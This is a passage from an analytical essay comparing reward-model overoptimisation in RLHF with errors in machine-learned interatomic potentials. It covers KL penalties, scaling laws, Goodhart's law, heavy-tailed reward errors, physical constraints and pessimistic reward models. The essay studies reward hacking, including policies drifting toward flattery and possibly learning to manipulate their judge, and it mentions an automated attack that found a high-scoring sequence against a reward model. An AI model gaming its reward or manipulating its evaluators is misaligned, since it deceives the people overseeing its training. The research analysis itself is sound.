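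If the penalty works as a stopping rule, its usefulness depends on where it stops the policy, which would explain some findings that seem to conflict. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, training with the penalty did much better than training without it. The unpenalised policy had moved far from its starting point and performed badly, so stopping earlier would have helped. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models and a quarter of the labels flipped. In that study, a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation with a single reward model also reduced performance considerably, presumably because it stopped the policy before performance peaked.

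Other methods can change the curve itself. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that overrated responses often sit on narrow peaks of the learned score, so they penalise steepness instead of distance. In their RLHF experiments, a GPT model judged the resulting policies better than those trained with the KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) steers the policy away from responses that the reward model's training data doesn't cover. It avoided overoptimisation at distances where the KL penalty had already failed.

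These results suggest that distance from the starting policy is a crude guide to where the proxy goes wrong. A policy can move far in a direction that the data covers well, or a short way into a region that it doesn't cover. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty on this distance a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage without correcting the proxy, whereas chemists refit their models to correct the fault.

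### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one for the height of the peak. In its model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p.

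Two limits follow. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contains no information about any others. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the data caps the gain. Movement caps it too, because a policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. Together,

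gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p = 0.01 and there are 10,000 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 201, its logarithm is 5.3, and the ceiling set by the data is 3.26σ. With a million comparisons, the logarithm is 9.9 and the ceiling is 4.45σ. A hundred times the data raises the ceiling by 37%, and another hundredfold increase would add only 21%. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound also suggests letting the policy move no more than 5.3 nats, because going further cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

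Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy give little evidence for the square root. The evidence was stronger for the larger proxies.

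They then drew the labels at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so when two options had similar scores, the worse one was often labelled as better. This changed about a third of the labels. The same form still explained around 95% of the variation, and the same upper bound provably holds, although plain log M now fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. These results suggest at most that this kind of noise preserves the general shape of the law.

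The theory treats responses as unrelated, while a real reward model learns something about one response from others like it. The number p is only a rough proxy for this. The law also doesn't describe the fall after the peak. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies or use human labels, and they name both as future work.

### What follows from a fixed judge

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policies overoptimised even though the labels never contradicted one another and the judge never changed. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without human inconsistency. An imperfect fit and a search that exploits it are enough, as they are for a learned potential. Inconsistency may well still add to the problem wherever people do the judging.

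The result supports the argument from analogy because it isolates a part of the problem that both fields share and that the chemists' loop was built to solve. Gao and colleagues derive a formula for the benefit of repeated relabelling. But experiments with a gold model can test remedies for overoptimisation only where the reference is stable and cannot be influenced, and those are the assumptions most in doubt for human judges.

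The setup also hides some failures. Gao and colleagues warn in the published version of their paper that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A proxy identical to the gold model would never appear overoptimised, however much people disliked the responses, because any mistake the two models share is scored as quality.

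Random label flips are also a mild form of human error, because independent errors average out as more labels are collected. More labels only reinforce a bias that most annotators share, and experiments with independent flips can't measure how much harm that does.

Experiments with a frozen judge also cannot show what happens when a policy learns to manipulate the judge. Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to deliberately manipulate even the proxy, because the models were too weak. They caution that their scaling laws may break down once models can do so.

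## Sampling at a temperature and searching for the highest score

According to premise 2, search exploits a learned model's errors in much the same way in both fields. The same formula describes a molecule at a fixed temperature and a policy trained with a KL penalty, which seems to support the premise. But the formula describes only the distribution each process reaches if it runs long enough, and most molecular simulations stop well before that.

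### One formula for molecules and policies

Given enough time at temperature T, a molecule visits each arrangement of its atoms with a probability that depends on the arrangement's energy E:

p = exp(−E/kT) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution. Boltzmann's constant k converts a temperature into an energy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the arrangement with the lowest energy.

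The policy that does best under a KL penalty of strength τ is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the penalty's strength a temperature (they write β for it, as most papers do). The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version. Using the formula for π*, one can rewrite the training objective as

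average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Negative reward therefore corresponds to energy, and τ corresponds to kT. The closest chemical analogue of the starting policy π₀ is the number of arrangements that count as the same state. A liquid has far more of these arrangements than a crystal, so heating can favour the liquid even though its energy is higher.

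Suppose the starting policy gives some flawed response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 3 points above everything else. With τ = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response by e³ ≈ 20, so it appears about once in 50,000 times. With τ = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, and the flawed response makes up 77% of the output.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested how well the formula describes training. Their 9-billion-parameter model repeatedly chose the next of 8 safety tests, or the next of 12 steps in a physics problem, and they measured the probability of each choice over eight rounds of reinforcement learning. The predicted changes in probability correlated with the measured ones at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem. To make these predictions, they had to fit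 an effective temperature, which was 3 to 3.5 times the nominal one because training stopped short of the optimum.

When developers reset π₀ to the latest policy after each round, every completed round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/τ), so m rounds have the same effect as one round at temperature τ/m. Repeated resets therefore lower the effective temperature, even if τ never changes.

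*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when τ = 0, the objective no longer refers to the starting model. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal policy then gives only the top-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward were perfect. It corresponds to cooling a molecule to absolute zero.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't yet explain why the average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. This would happen if scores under the starting policy were normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The factor exp(r/τ) would then raise the average score by σ²/τ and produce a KL divergence of σ²/(2τ²) nats, so the gain would be σ√(2 · KL). This is also the largest gain that movement alone can produce in the model of Aouad and colleagues.

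### A false well half an electronvolt too deep

A simulation at room temperature is only partly protected from errors in the learned potential by the fact that it samples arrangements, whereas training searches for the highest score. At 300 K, kT is about 0.026 eV. If the potential makes one valley 0.5 eV too deep, the odds of finding the molecule there at equilibrium are too high by a factor of exp(0.5/0.026), or more than 200 million.

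Half an electronvolt isn't a far-fetched error. For 50 atoms it comes to 10 meV per atom, which is within the usual range for a fitted potential. (Much of that error is the same for similar arrangements and cancels when one compares them, so few valleys will be wrong by the full amount.)

An error in the other direction does much less damage. A false bump 0.5 eV high makes the simulation visit that arrangement 200 million times less often than it should, which matters only if the arrangement is a real stable structure or lies on the way to one. Similarly, when a reward model underrates a good response, the policy loses that answer but usually has others.

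A simulation stays out of false wells mainly because it doesn't reach equilibrium. To enter a well, the atoms usually have to cross an energy barrier, which a standard estimate says happens 10¹³ · exp(−barrier/kT) times per second. At 300 K they cross a barrier of 0.5 eV about once in 25 microseconds, so a nanosecond simulation has about one chance in 25,000 of crossing it. A barrier of 1 eV takes nearly two hours of simulated time, which is too long for anyone to run. Chemists also usually start from a known structure, where the potential has plenty of training data.

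This protection is limited because the atoms cross a barrier of 0.1 eV in about 5 picoseconds, and the barrier is part of the learned surface, so it may be lower than the true barrier. Chemists who push a simulation over barriers to observe a rare reaction lose much of the protection.

### Why text offers less protection

Reinforcement learning shares two of these safeguards. A policy starts from a pretrained model whose responses are mostly sensible, and developers can stop training early. It has no real counterpart to the energy barrier. The closest is the improbability of some responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, but that this can be astronomically small.

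An exploit's low probability is a weaker safeguard than an energy barrier because the policy samples each response from scratch and doesn't have to pass through bad responses to reach an overrated one. If an exploit turns up once in a million responses, a training run of ten million responses will produce it about ten times. Each time, the algorithm makes the exploit more probable, whereas a molecule that crosses a barrier doesn't lower that barrier for the next simulation.

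Training can lead the policy in small steps to responses it would never give at first. A slightly flattering answer may score slightly better than a plain one, and once slight flattery is common, the policy will sometimes produce stronger flattery, which may score better still. The policy also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a trick that raises the score on questions about essays can spread to questions about medicine. Simulating one molecule has no such effect on the simulation of another, even when both use the same potential.

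The temperature is often low as well. Ackermann and colleagues observe that some recent work omits the KL penalty, citing the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the standard PPO algorithm has its own KL term for each step, so training without the penalty is still somewhat restrained. But limiting each step slows the policy down without limiting how far it can eventually go.

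### Searching for the lowest energy

Training a policy is more like crystal-structure prediction than ordinary molecular dynamics. In crystal-structure prediction, a chemist specifies only the chemical formula, and a program searches for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. The program starts from random structures and is designed to get past barriers, so it lacks the main protections of a thermal simulation.

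One such method, minima hopping, alternates short runs of high-temperature molecular dynamics, which move the atoms out of one energy valley, with relaxations that take them to the bottom of another. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) used it to search for the structures of 15 elements with five universal potentials, learned potentials meant to work for most of the periodic table. They did 20 runs of 200 hops for each element and cell size.

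Their main score measured how many known low-energy structures a potential recovered, with double weight for the most stable one. They also checked whether it ranked pairs of recovered structures in the same order as DFT, and how often relaxations failed. All five potentials found the two lowest-energy structures of silicon but did poorly on the ranking, which is a strict test because the structures often differ by only a few meV per atom.

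The potential with the smoothest energy surface, PET-MAD, had the fewest failed relaxations but generally recovered the fewest known structures. For tellurium, the relaxations went well with every potential, yet none found the known structures. For magnesium, many relaxations failed, but four of the five potentials still recovered every known structure. A search that runs smoothly therefore isn't evidence that the energy surface is accurate, and smoothing the learned reward may not be enough to stop overoptimisation.

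The recovery score doesn't count false wells. The best evidence on them comes from *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve universal potentials on twelve compounds. The researchers used a program that altered and recombined a population of 100 crystal structures over 100 generations, and they then relaxed the best candidates again with DFT.

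All twelve potentials failed on silver perchlorate. Its true structure contains perchlorate groups, each with a chlorine atom surrounded by four oxygens, but every potential assigned lower energies to false structures containing free oxygen molecules. Eleven of them put the lowest-energy false structure 157 to 221 meV per atom below the true one, and the twelfth put it about 10,000 meV below. Even 157 meV per atom comes to 0.94 eV for each six-atom unit of the compound, almost twice the error in the example above. Marcial and colleagues think that the training data contained too little molecular oxygen and that adding such structures should easily fix the problem.

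Four of the potentials found the correct structure of every compound in the main comparison except silver perchlorate. The oldest potential, M3GNet from 2022, ranked a false structure above the correct one for almost all of these compounds.

One search exposed an error in the reference. For Na₂CN₂, it found a structure that PBE, the version of DFT behind most of these potentials, puts 1.9 meV per atom below the known one in energy, while every other version tested puts it at least 16 meV per atom above. Another search found a new structure of MgB₃C₃ that every version of DFT tested ranked as more stable than those already proposed.

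Premise 2 is therefore quite accurate for structure search and much less so for ordinary molecular dynamics. But a structure search ends with a shortlist that researchers can check with DFT, so a false structure usually wastes only a few calculations. (For silver perchlorate, the check would reject the false structures, but the true one wasn't on the list.) The nearest equivalent in reward modelling is to have the reward model pick twenty responses out of thousands and then have a person choose among them. Reinforcement learning produces a new policy instead of a shortlist, and any reward-model errors exploited during training have already changed how that policy responds.

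### Why the true reward can turn downwards

Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how this can happen even when the learned reward contains no extreme errors.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible lists of frequencies fill a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a fixed direction in the same space. If the angle between the learned reward and the true one is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the learned reward raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to turn to move along it.

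For a two-dimensional example, suppose the true reward increases to the north and the learned reward to the north-east. A policy moving north-east gains on both until it meets a wall that runs 20 degrees south of east. If it then slides east along the wall, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, because each metre takes it 0.42 metres further north-east but also 0.34 metres further south.

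Structural optimisation can fail in a related way, because the true energy falls only while the learned forces point within 90 degrees of the true forces.

Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. They increased optimisation pressure by lowering a number that acts much like a temperature. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

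Karwowski and colleagues also derived a stopping rule for developers who can put an upper limit on the angle between the learned and true rewards. Training stops when the gain in learned reward per unit of movement is so small that the true reward might be falling. The rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it also stopped runs that would have kept improving. Developers also have to estimate the angle, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement.

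### When the KL penalty stops working

Developers often rely on the KL penalty instead of such a rule. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned score as true quality plus an error, and find that whether the penalty is enough to keep quality up depends on how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

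For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion is overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score at least 10 points higher, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead gives responses with errors above a million, once in 100,000 times, gains at least as much with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require 50 nats.

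The penalty falls almost to zero as the exploit becomes more extreme, and true quality barely changes because nearly all the responses are ordinary. In the Boltzmann formula, Z becomes infinite and there is no optimal policy. The physical counterpart would be a potential in which two atoms attract each other ever more strongly as they approach, with no short-range repulsion.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled text looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They then used an automated attack to find a high-scoring sequence for the larger model, but the sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.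 These results suggest light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall with a frozen judge. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in real reward models aren't independent of quality.

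They give an example of how this can matter. Let quality be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but its scores for middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average, have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. To score 6, a perfectly scored response has to be a one-in-a-billion response, while a middling one needs only an error about three standard deviations above average. Almost every response with such a score is therefore middling, so however high a score one selects for, the average quality stays within one standard deviation of where it started. (Kwa and colleagues say that it returns to zero. In fact it approaches one standard deviation, because the best of the middling responses need the smallest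 errors.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had also concluded that the tail of the error decides whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds a case where large errors go with low quality. In that case, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster, so a developer can't judge whether optimisation is safe from the weight of the tail alone.

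The most direct reply to Kwa and colleagues on the penalty itself comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which charges more for making a very rare response common. In its order-2 form, it is

log of the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses

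In the example above, the policy that aims for errors above 1,000 makes those responses ten million times as common. This measure gives 11.5 nats for that policy instead of 0.15, and 18.4 nats for the policy that aims for errors above a million. The figure now rises as the exploit becomes more extreme, instead of falling.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed budget of Rényi divergence limits how far heavy-tailed errors can inflate the score. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation and kept the learned and gold rewards in better agreement than the KL penalty did. For the KL penalty, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees for learning with an imperfect model, but only when the noise is light-tailed.

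Developers can also cap the score, which rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap distorts the goal when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as it is for a trading program whose profits depend on a few huge gains. A cap doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation either. The learned rewards in Karwowski and colleagues' small worlds were all bounded, and the true reward still fell in about a fifth of the experiments.

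## Physical laws that limit errors far from the data

Premise 3 of the argument from analogy holds only if reward modelling has something like the physical facts that chemists build into a learned potential. Such a fact must be true of the reference and must rule out large errors where there is no training data. Several of the best-known physical constraints are true of the reference but don't rule out those errors.

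### What each constraint rules out

Rotating, shifting or mirroring a molecule doesn't change its energy. Neither does swapping two atoms of the same element, because the numbering of atoms is arbitrary, as Wang, Takaba and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the design space between molecular mechanics and machine learning force fields*. A function with these symmetries can't give a molecule different energies in different orientations. A DFT calculation for one arrangement of methane's atoms therefore fixes the energy for every orientation and for all 24 ways of numbering its four hydrogens.

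Energy conservation requires the forces to be the slope of a single energy surface, so that moving the atoms around a closed loop takes no net work. Some potentials predict forces directly, without computing an energy, and their forces aren't guaranteed to meet this requirement. If an atom gains 1 meV each time it goes round a small loop, and each loop takes 10 femtoseconds, it gains 100 eV in a nanosecond.

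Smoothness means that the energy has no false jumps, bumps or dips as a bond stretches. These errors can give the atoms sudden kicks or trap them in small wells.

Locality means that an atom's energy depends only on its surroundings, usually out to a cut-off of several ångströms. It stops distant atoms from having spurious effects, and it lets a potential fitted to small systems handle a large one made of familiar parts. But locality is an approximation. Two opposite unit charges 10 Å apart in empty space still have an interaction energy of 1.4 eV, although in most materials other charges screen much of it. Wang and colleagues note that learned potentials usually ignore such long-range interactions. Because the energy of two charges falls off as 1/r, chemists can add that formula and fit only the remainder, which rules out false values at large distances.

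### Two argon atoms at an impossible distance

Repulsion at short range meets both conditions. Two argon atoms attract each other weakly, and their energy is lowest at a separation of about 3.8 Å, in a well 0.012 eV deep. Closer in, they repel strongly. Atoms in liquid argon hardly ever come within 3 Å of each other, so training data from a simulation of the liquid has no examples at 1 Å, and a flexible function fitted to that data can take any value there. If it gave −20 eV, two atoms that reached this false well would never leave, because 20 eV is almost 800 times the thermal energy at room temperature.

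A chemist can add a formula for the repulsion between nuclei, usually the Ziegler–Biersack–Littmark (ZBL) potential:

V(r) = 14.4 eV·Å × (Z₁Z₂/r) × φ(r)

Z₁ and Z₂ are the nuclear charges, and φ falls from 1 towards 0 with distance because electrons screen the nuclei. For two argon atoms (Z = 18) at 1 Å, φ is about 0.015 and V is about 72 eV. The network has to learn only the difference between DFT and this formula. If the network is wrong by −20 eV at 1 Å, the total is about 52 eV, which is still far too high for atoms at room temperature to reach.

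The formula prevents false wells only where it is larger than the error. At 1.5 Å it gives 13 eV, so an error of −20 eV would still leave a false well 7 eV deep. In *ILMlip*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) prevent this by multiplying an atom's learned energy by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the repulsion rises from zero to 10 eV. Above 10 eV, only the repulsion acts. They added the factor after stress tests of earlier versions showed false wells at very short distances. Together with a second safeguard for very dense arrangements, it raised the held-out force error by 0.6%, no more than the difference between two training runs of the same design, so test error alone would have given a developer no reason to add it.

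At 1 Å, the repulsion formula only has to give an energy high enough to push the atoms apart. It doesn't have to be accurate, because an energy that is too high there does no harm. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a set of tests for learned potentials, checks for this repulsion directly by measuring whether the energy rises steadily as two atoms approach each other.

### Do the constraints keep simulations stable?

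Fu and colleagues included two versions of one design in their benchmark. GemNet-T computes forces from an energy, while GemNet-dT predicts them directly and needn't conserve energy.

| System (length of a full run) | GemNet-T | GemNet-dT |
|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide, a small peptide (5 ns) | 6 of 6 runs finished | 0 of 6 runs finished |
| Lithium conductor (50 ps) | 50 ps | 50 ps |
| Water (500 ps) | 25 ps | 7 ps |
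| Aspirin (300 ps) | 72 ps | 192 ps |
| Ethanol (300 ps) | 169 ps | 300 ps |
| Naphthalene (300 ps) | 8 ps | 25 ps |
| Salicylic acid (300 ps) | 26 ps | 94 ps |

On the peptide, GemNet-dT failed almost at once in every run, even though its held-out force error was slightly lower. Fu and colleagues took this to suggest that energy conservation has a strong stabilising effect, but the rest of their results make that doubtful. Both versions were stable on the lithium conductor, where GemNet-dT was also 2.6 times as fast, and GemNet-dT lasted longer on all four organic molecules. Energy conservation removes one cause of failure but leaves others, since five other designs that conserve energy finished none of their peptide runs.

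The evidence for smoothness is cleaner, because *From Evaluation to Design* compares versions of one network with nearly equal force errors. Its test stretches and compresses one bond in each of 485 molecules and measures how abruptly the learned forces change compared with DFT forces. A lower score means a smoother surface. Two design changes cut the score from 97 to 43, while the held-out force error fell only from 3.02 to 2.94 meV/Å. In simulations at 2,000 K, the largest temperature jump within 10 femtoseconds fell from 9,734 K to 490 K on average. The improvement was much smaller at 3,000 K and 5,000 K. Larger versions of the network had lower force errors but rougher surfaces far from equilibrium.

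Some developers now drop constraints on purpose, arguing that predicting forces directly gives a better balance of speed and accuracy and that a network can learn energy conservation from data. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi (2024) replies that violations of energy conservation are hard to monitor and correct, and recommends training on direct forces first, fine-tuning with forces computed from an energy, and using both in the simulation. In constant-energy simulations in *From Evaluation to Design*, the energy drifted by 260 eV per atom when a potential predicted forces directly, against less than 0.001 eV when it computed them from an energy. Yet the direct-force version had the smoother surface, so a potential can satisfy one constraint better by giving up another.

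### Fourteen checks that need no reference

Physical laws also let chemists test a potential without running DFT, because the right answer is already known. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, applied fourteen such checks, called PESCERT, to 64 pretrained potentials. One check rotates a cluster of atoms and tests whether its energy stays the same. Another pushes atom A and measures the force on atom B, then does the reverse and tests whether the two responses match. Each check turns the deviation d from the exact answer into a score, exp(−d/λ), where λ sets how strict the check is. The overall score is the geometric mean, so one bad failure can make it very low.

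All 64 potentials had low reported errors on held-out data, but their overall scores ran from 0.95 down to 0.01. The check is so strict that a deviation of ten times λ scores 0.00005, so a low score doesn't always mean a potential is poor. PET-OAM-XL, one of the best potentials at predicting which crystals are stable, scored 0.11, mainly because it has to learn rotational symmetry from data. Hänseroth and Dreßler call a high score "necessary, not sufficient". The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula, scored 0.99 but describes real materials poorly.

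To test what happens when a chemist adapts a universal potential to one material, they also fine-tuned the same potential in three ways on 572 DFT calculations of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. Adjusting all of the network's parameters gave the lowest held-out force error but lowered the PESCERT score from 0.91 to 0.04. This version still had exact rotational symmetry and conserved energy, but it failed other checks, including one for whether the joint interaction of three atoms fades as one of them moves away.

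Hänseroth and Dreßler then simulated a different sulfur crystal at 300 K. With this potential, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The original potential and the other two fine-tuned versions completed all 10,000 steps. The researchers had made one of those versions by training only small added matrices, leaving the original parameters unchanged, and the other by continuing to train on some of the original data. The symmetries and energy conservation held throughout the failed run, so those two constraints alone don't bound errors far from the data.

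### An error that obeys every law

The constraints don't prevent softening, even in principle. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) found that three universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, consistently underestimate energies and forces at surfaces, at defects and in other high-energy arrangements. Their training data comes mostly from near the bottoms of energy valleys, so the valleys they learn are too shallow.

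No physical constraint rules out this error. Suppose a learned energy is 80% of the true energy everywhere. It has all the right symmetries, conserves energy, is just as smooth and still rises steeply at short range. But a barrier of 0.5 eV becomes 0.4 eV, so at 300 K atoms cross it almost 50 times too often. Because the error is so regular, fine-tuning with a single additional data point was enough to correct it, but that point has to come from the reference because it can't be derived from physical laws.

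### Candidate laws for preferences

Transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C then A beats C, is the closest analogue of energy conservation. A reward model gives each response one score, so the score differences around a loop of comparisons add up to zero, just as the work done around a closed path does when the forces come from a single energy function. The Bradley–Terry formula is stricter. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. People's choices needn't match these percentages, and people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But even if everyone's choices were perfectly transitive, transitivity would exclude very little, because any list of scores gives a transitive ranking, however absurd the scores are.

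Developers can easily make a reward model indifferent to answer order by having it score each response separately. Human judges aren't reliably indifferent, and a tired annotator may favour whichever answer came first. AI graders that compare two answers can have the same bias, so Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, randomised the order when GPT-4o judged their policies. Unlike rotational symmetry, which DFT actually obeys, indifference to order is a standard that judges should meet but often may not. Imposing it may improve on the judge, but it doesn't help a developer identify which unfamiliar responses are bad.

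Indifference to rewording resembles rotational symmetry, but it holds only roughly. Every rotation of a molecule can be generated by a formula and leaves the energy exactly the same. There is no such formula for all the sentences with a given meaning, and people don't value them equally. A patient may well prefer a plain explanation to a technical one with the same content. The search can exploit small violations of the constraint. Suppose rewording a response changes its learned score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of 1,000 versions will score about 1 point above the average. The formula that converts scores into preferences would then predict that people choose it over an average version 73% of the time, even though the content is the same.

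Corrections for length address a known fault in reward models. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, list length among the features that reward models wrongly rely on. They train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict annotators' choices. This can't remove a preference for length that the annotators share, because length then helps predict their choices.

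There is also no law that gives the right length for a response. When Wang and Xiong added a length penalty to ordinary training, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 16.1% to 12.5% on one benchmark. When the benchmark corrected for length, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 16.2%. Whether the penalty helped depends on which version of the benchmark is the reference. People's preferences don't settle this, because they want thoroughness for some questions and a single word for others.

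Bounded scores limit how much the reward model can overrate any response. Wang and Xiong used a language model to extract yes-or-no rules from the reasons for preferring one answer to another, then rewarded the share of rules that a response satisfied. They report less reward hacking than with a learned reward model alone. However, they added this share to an ordinary reward-model score, so the total had no fixed limit. The AI grader was also inconsistent. When it judged the same response against the same rule 100 times, only about 83% of its verdicts agreed with the majority on average. People who rate answers from 1 to 10 also give bounded scores, but the rating form sets that limit, so it doesn't show that the value of an answer has a maximum.

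### Pessimism and the KL penalty

Pessimism is the closest counterpart to the repulsion between nuclei. A pessimistic reward model gives low scores where it has little data, which steers the search away from those regions. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* describes a method that repeatedly samples several responses, selects the one with the highest score, and lowers its score relative to ordinary responses, as far as the human comparisons allow. Selecting summaries with the adjusted reward model raised their win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Miao and colleagues found that overoptimised responses lie unusually far from the starting policy's responses in their reward model's internal representation, and they penalise that distance.

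These methods seem to work, but human judgement doesn't obey the rule behind them. Nuclei repel each other at 1 Å, whereas a response unlike any in the training data may be nonsense or the best answer anyone has given. Pessimism about unfamiliar responses is a sensible policy for a developer who fears overrated responses more than missed opportunities, but it doesn't show how the judge would rate them.

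The KL penalty also discourages unusual responses, but it does so by limiting the policy, without any prior knowledge of the judge. If a developer replaces a judge who likes brevity with one who likes detail, the penalty stays the same. If the starting policy gives a correct but unusual proof once in a million responses, and a piece of flattering nonsense equally rarely, raising either to the same frequency incurs the same penalty in nats.

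The chemical equivalent would be a spring that holds each atom near its starting position. These springs would keep argon atoms out of a false well at 1 Å, but they would also prevent any chemical reaction, which the repulsion formula allows. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model, without the penalty, moved far from its starting point and still performed well.

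### Pretraining as a prior

A defender of premise 3 can reply that reward models have a strong prior, because each starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. From that training, the defender can argue, the model gets information that nobody could write down as a formula about what people find helpful, rude or false. Chemistry offers some support. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that starting from a universal potential improves accuracy outside the fine-tuning data and makes better use of each DFT calculation. The fine-tuned potentials also capture some long-range effects without an explicit formula for them.

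A prior can be learned, but it may fail outside its training data, whereas an exact symmetry holds even for arrangements of atoms that nobody has computed. A learned prior also inherits the biases of its data, as softening shows. Human writing contains a lot of flattery and confident error that readers liked, so pretraining may teach a reward model what pleases people rather than what they would endorse after checking.

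Fine-tuning can also damage the prior, as it did in the molybdenum disulfide experiment. Developers of reward models run a similar risk when they fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of comparisons and test it on similar ones. They could train only small added matrices or continue training on some of the original data, the two methods that kept the sulfur crystal stable. A chemist could test whether this had worked with fourteen checks whose right answers come from physics, but for a reward model most of the right answers would have to come from the judge.

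## Whether the reference gives one stable answer

Premise 4, that the reference gives one stable answer, combines four properties that don't always go together. A reference is repeatable if asking it the same question in the same way gives the same answer. It is consistent if its answers are transitive and so fit a single ranking. It is shared if different judges, or different computer programs, give the same answer. It is constant if the answer will be the same next year.

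A reference can have all four properties and still be wrong. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) follows the methodologist Krippendorff in distinguishing accuracy from stability (whether people agree with themselves) and reproducibility (whether they agree with one another). Gao and colleagues' gold model, which preferred the pothole to the sponge, was stable but inaccurate.

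### One energy for each arrangement of atoms

Once a chemist has chosen a version of DFT and its numerical settings, every arrangement of atoms has one energy. Energies are numbers, so they always form a single ranking.

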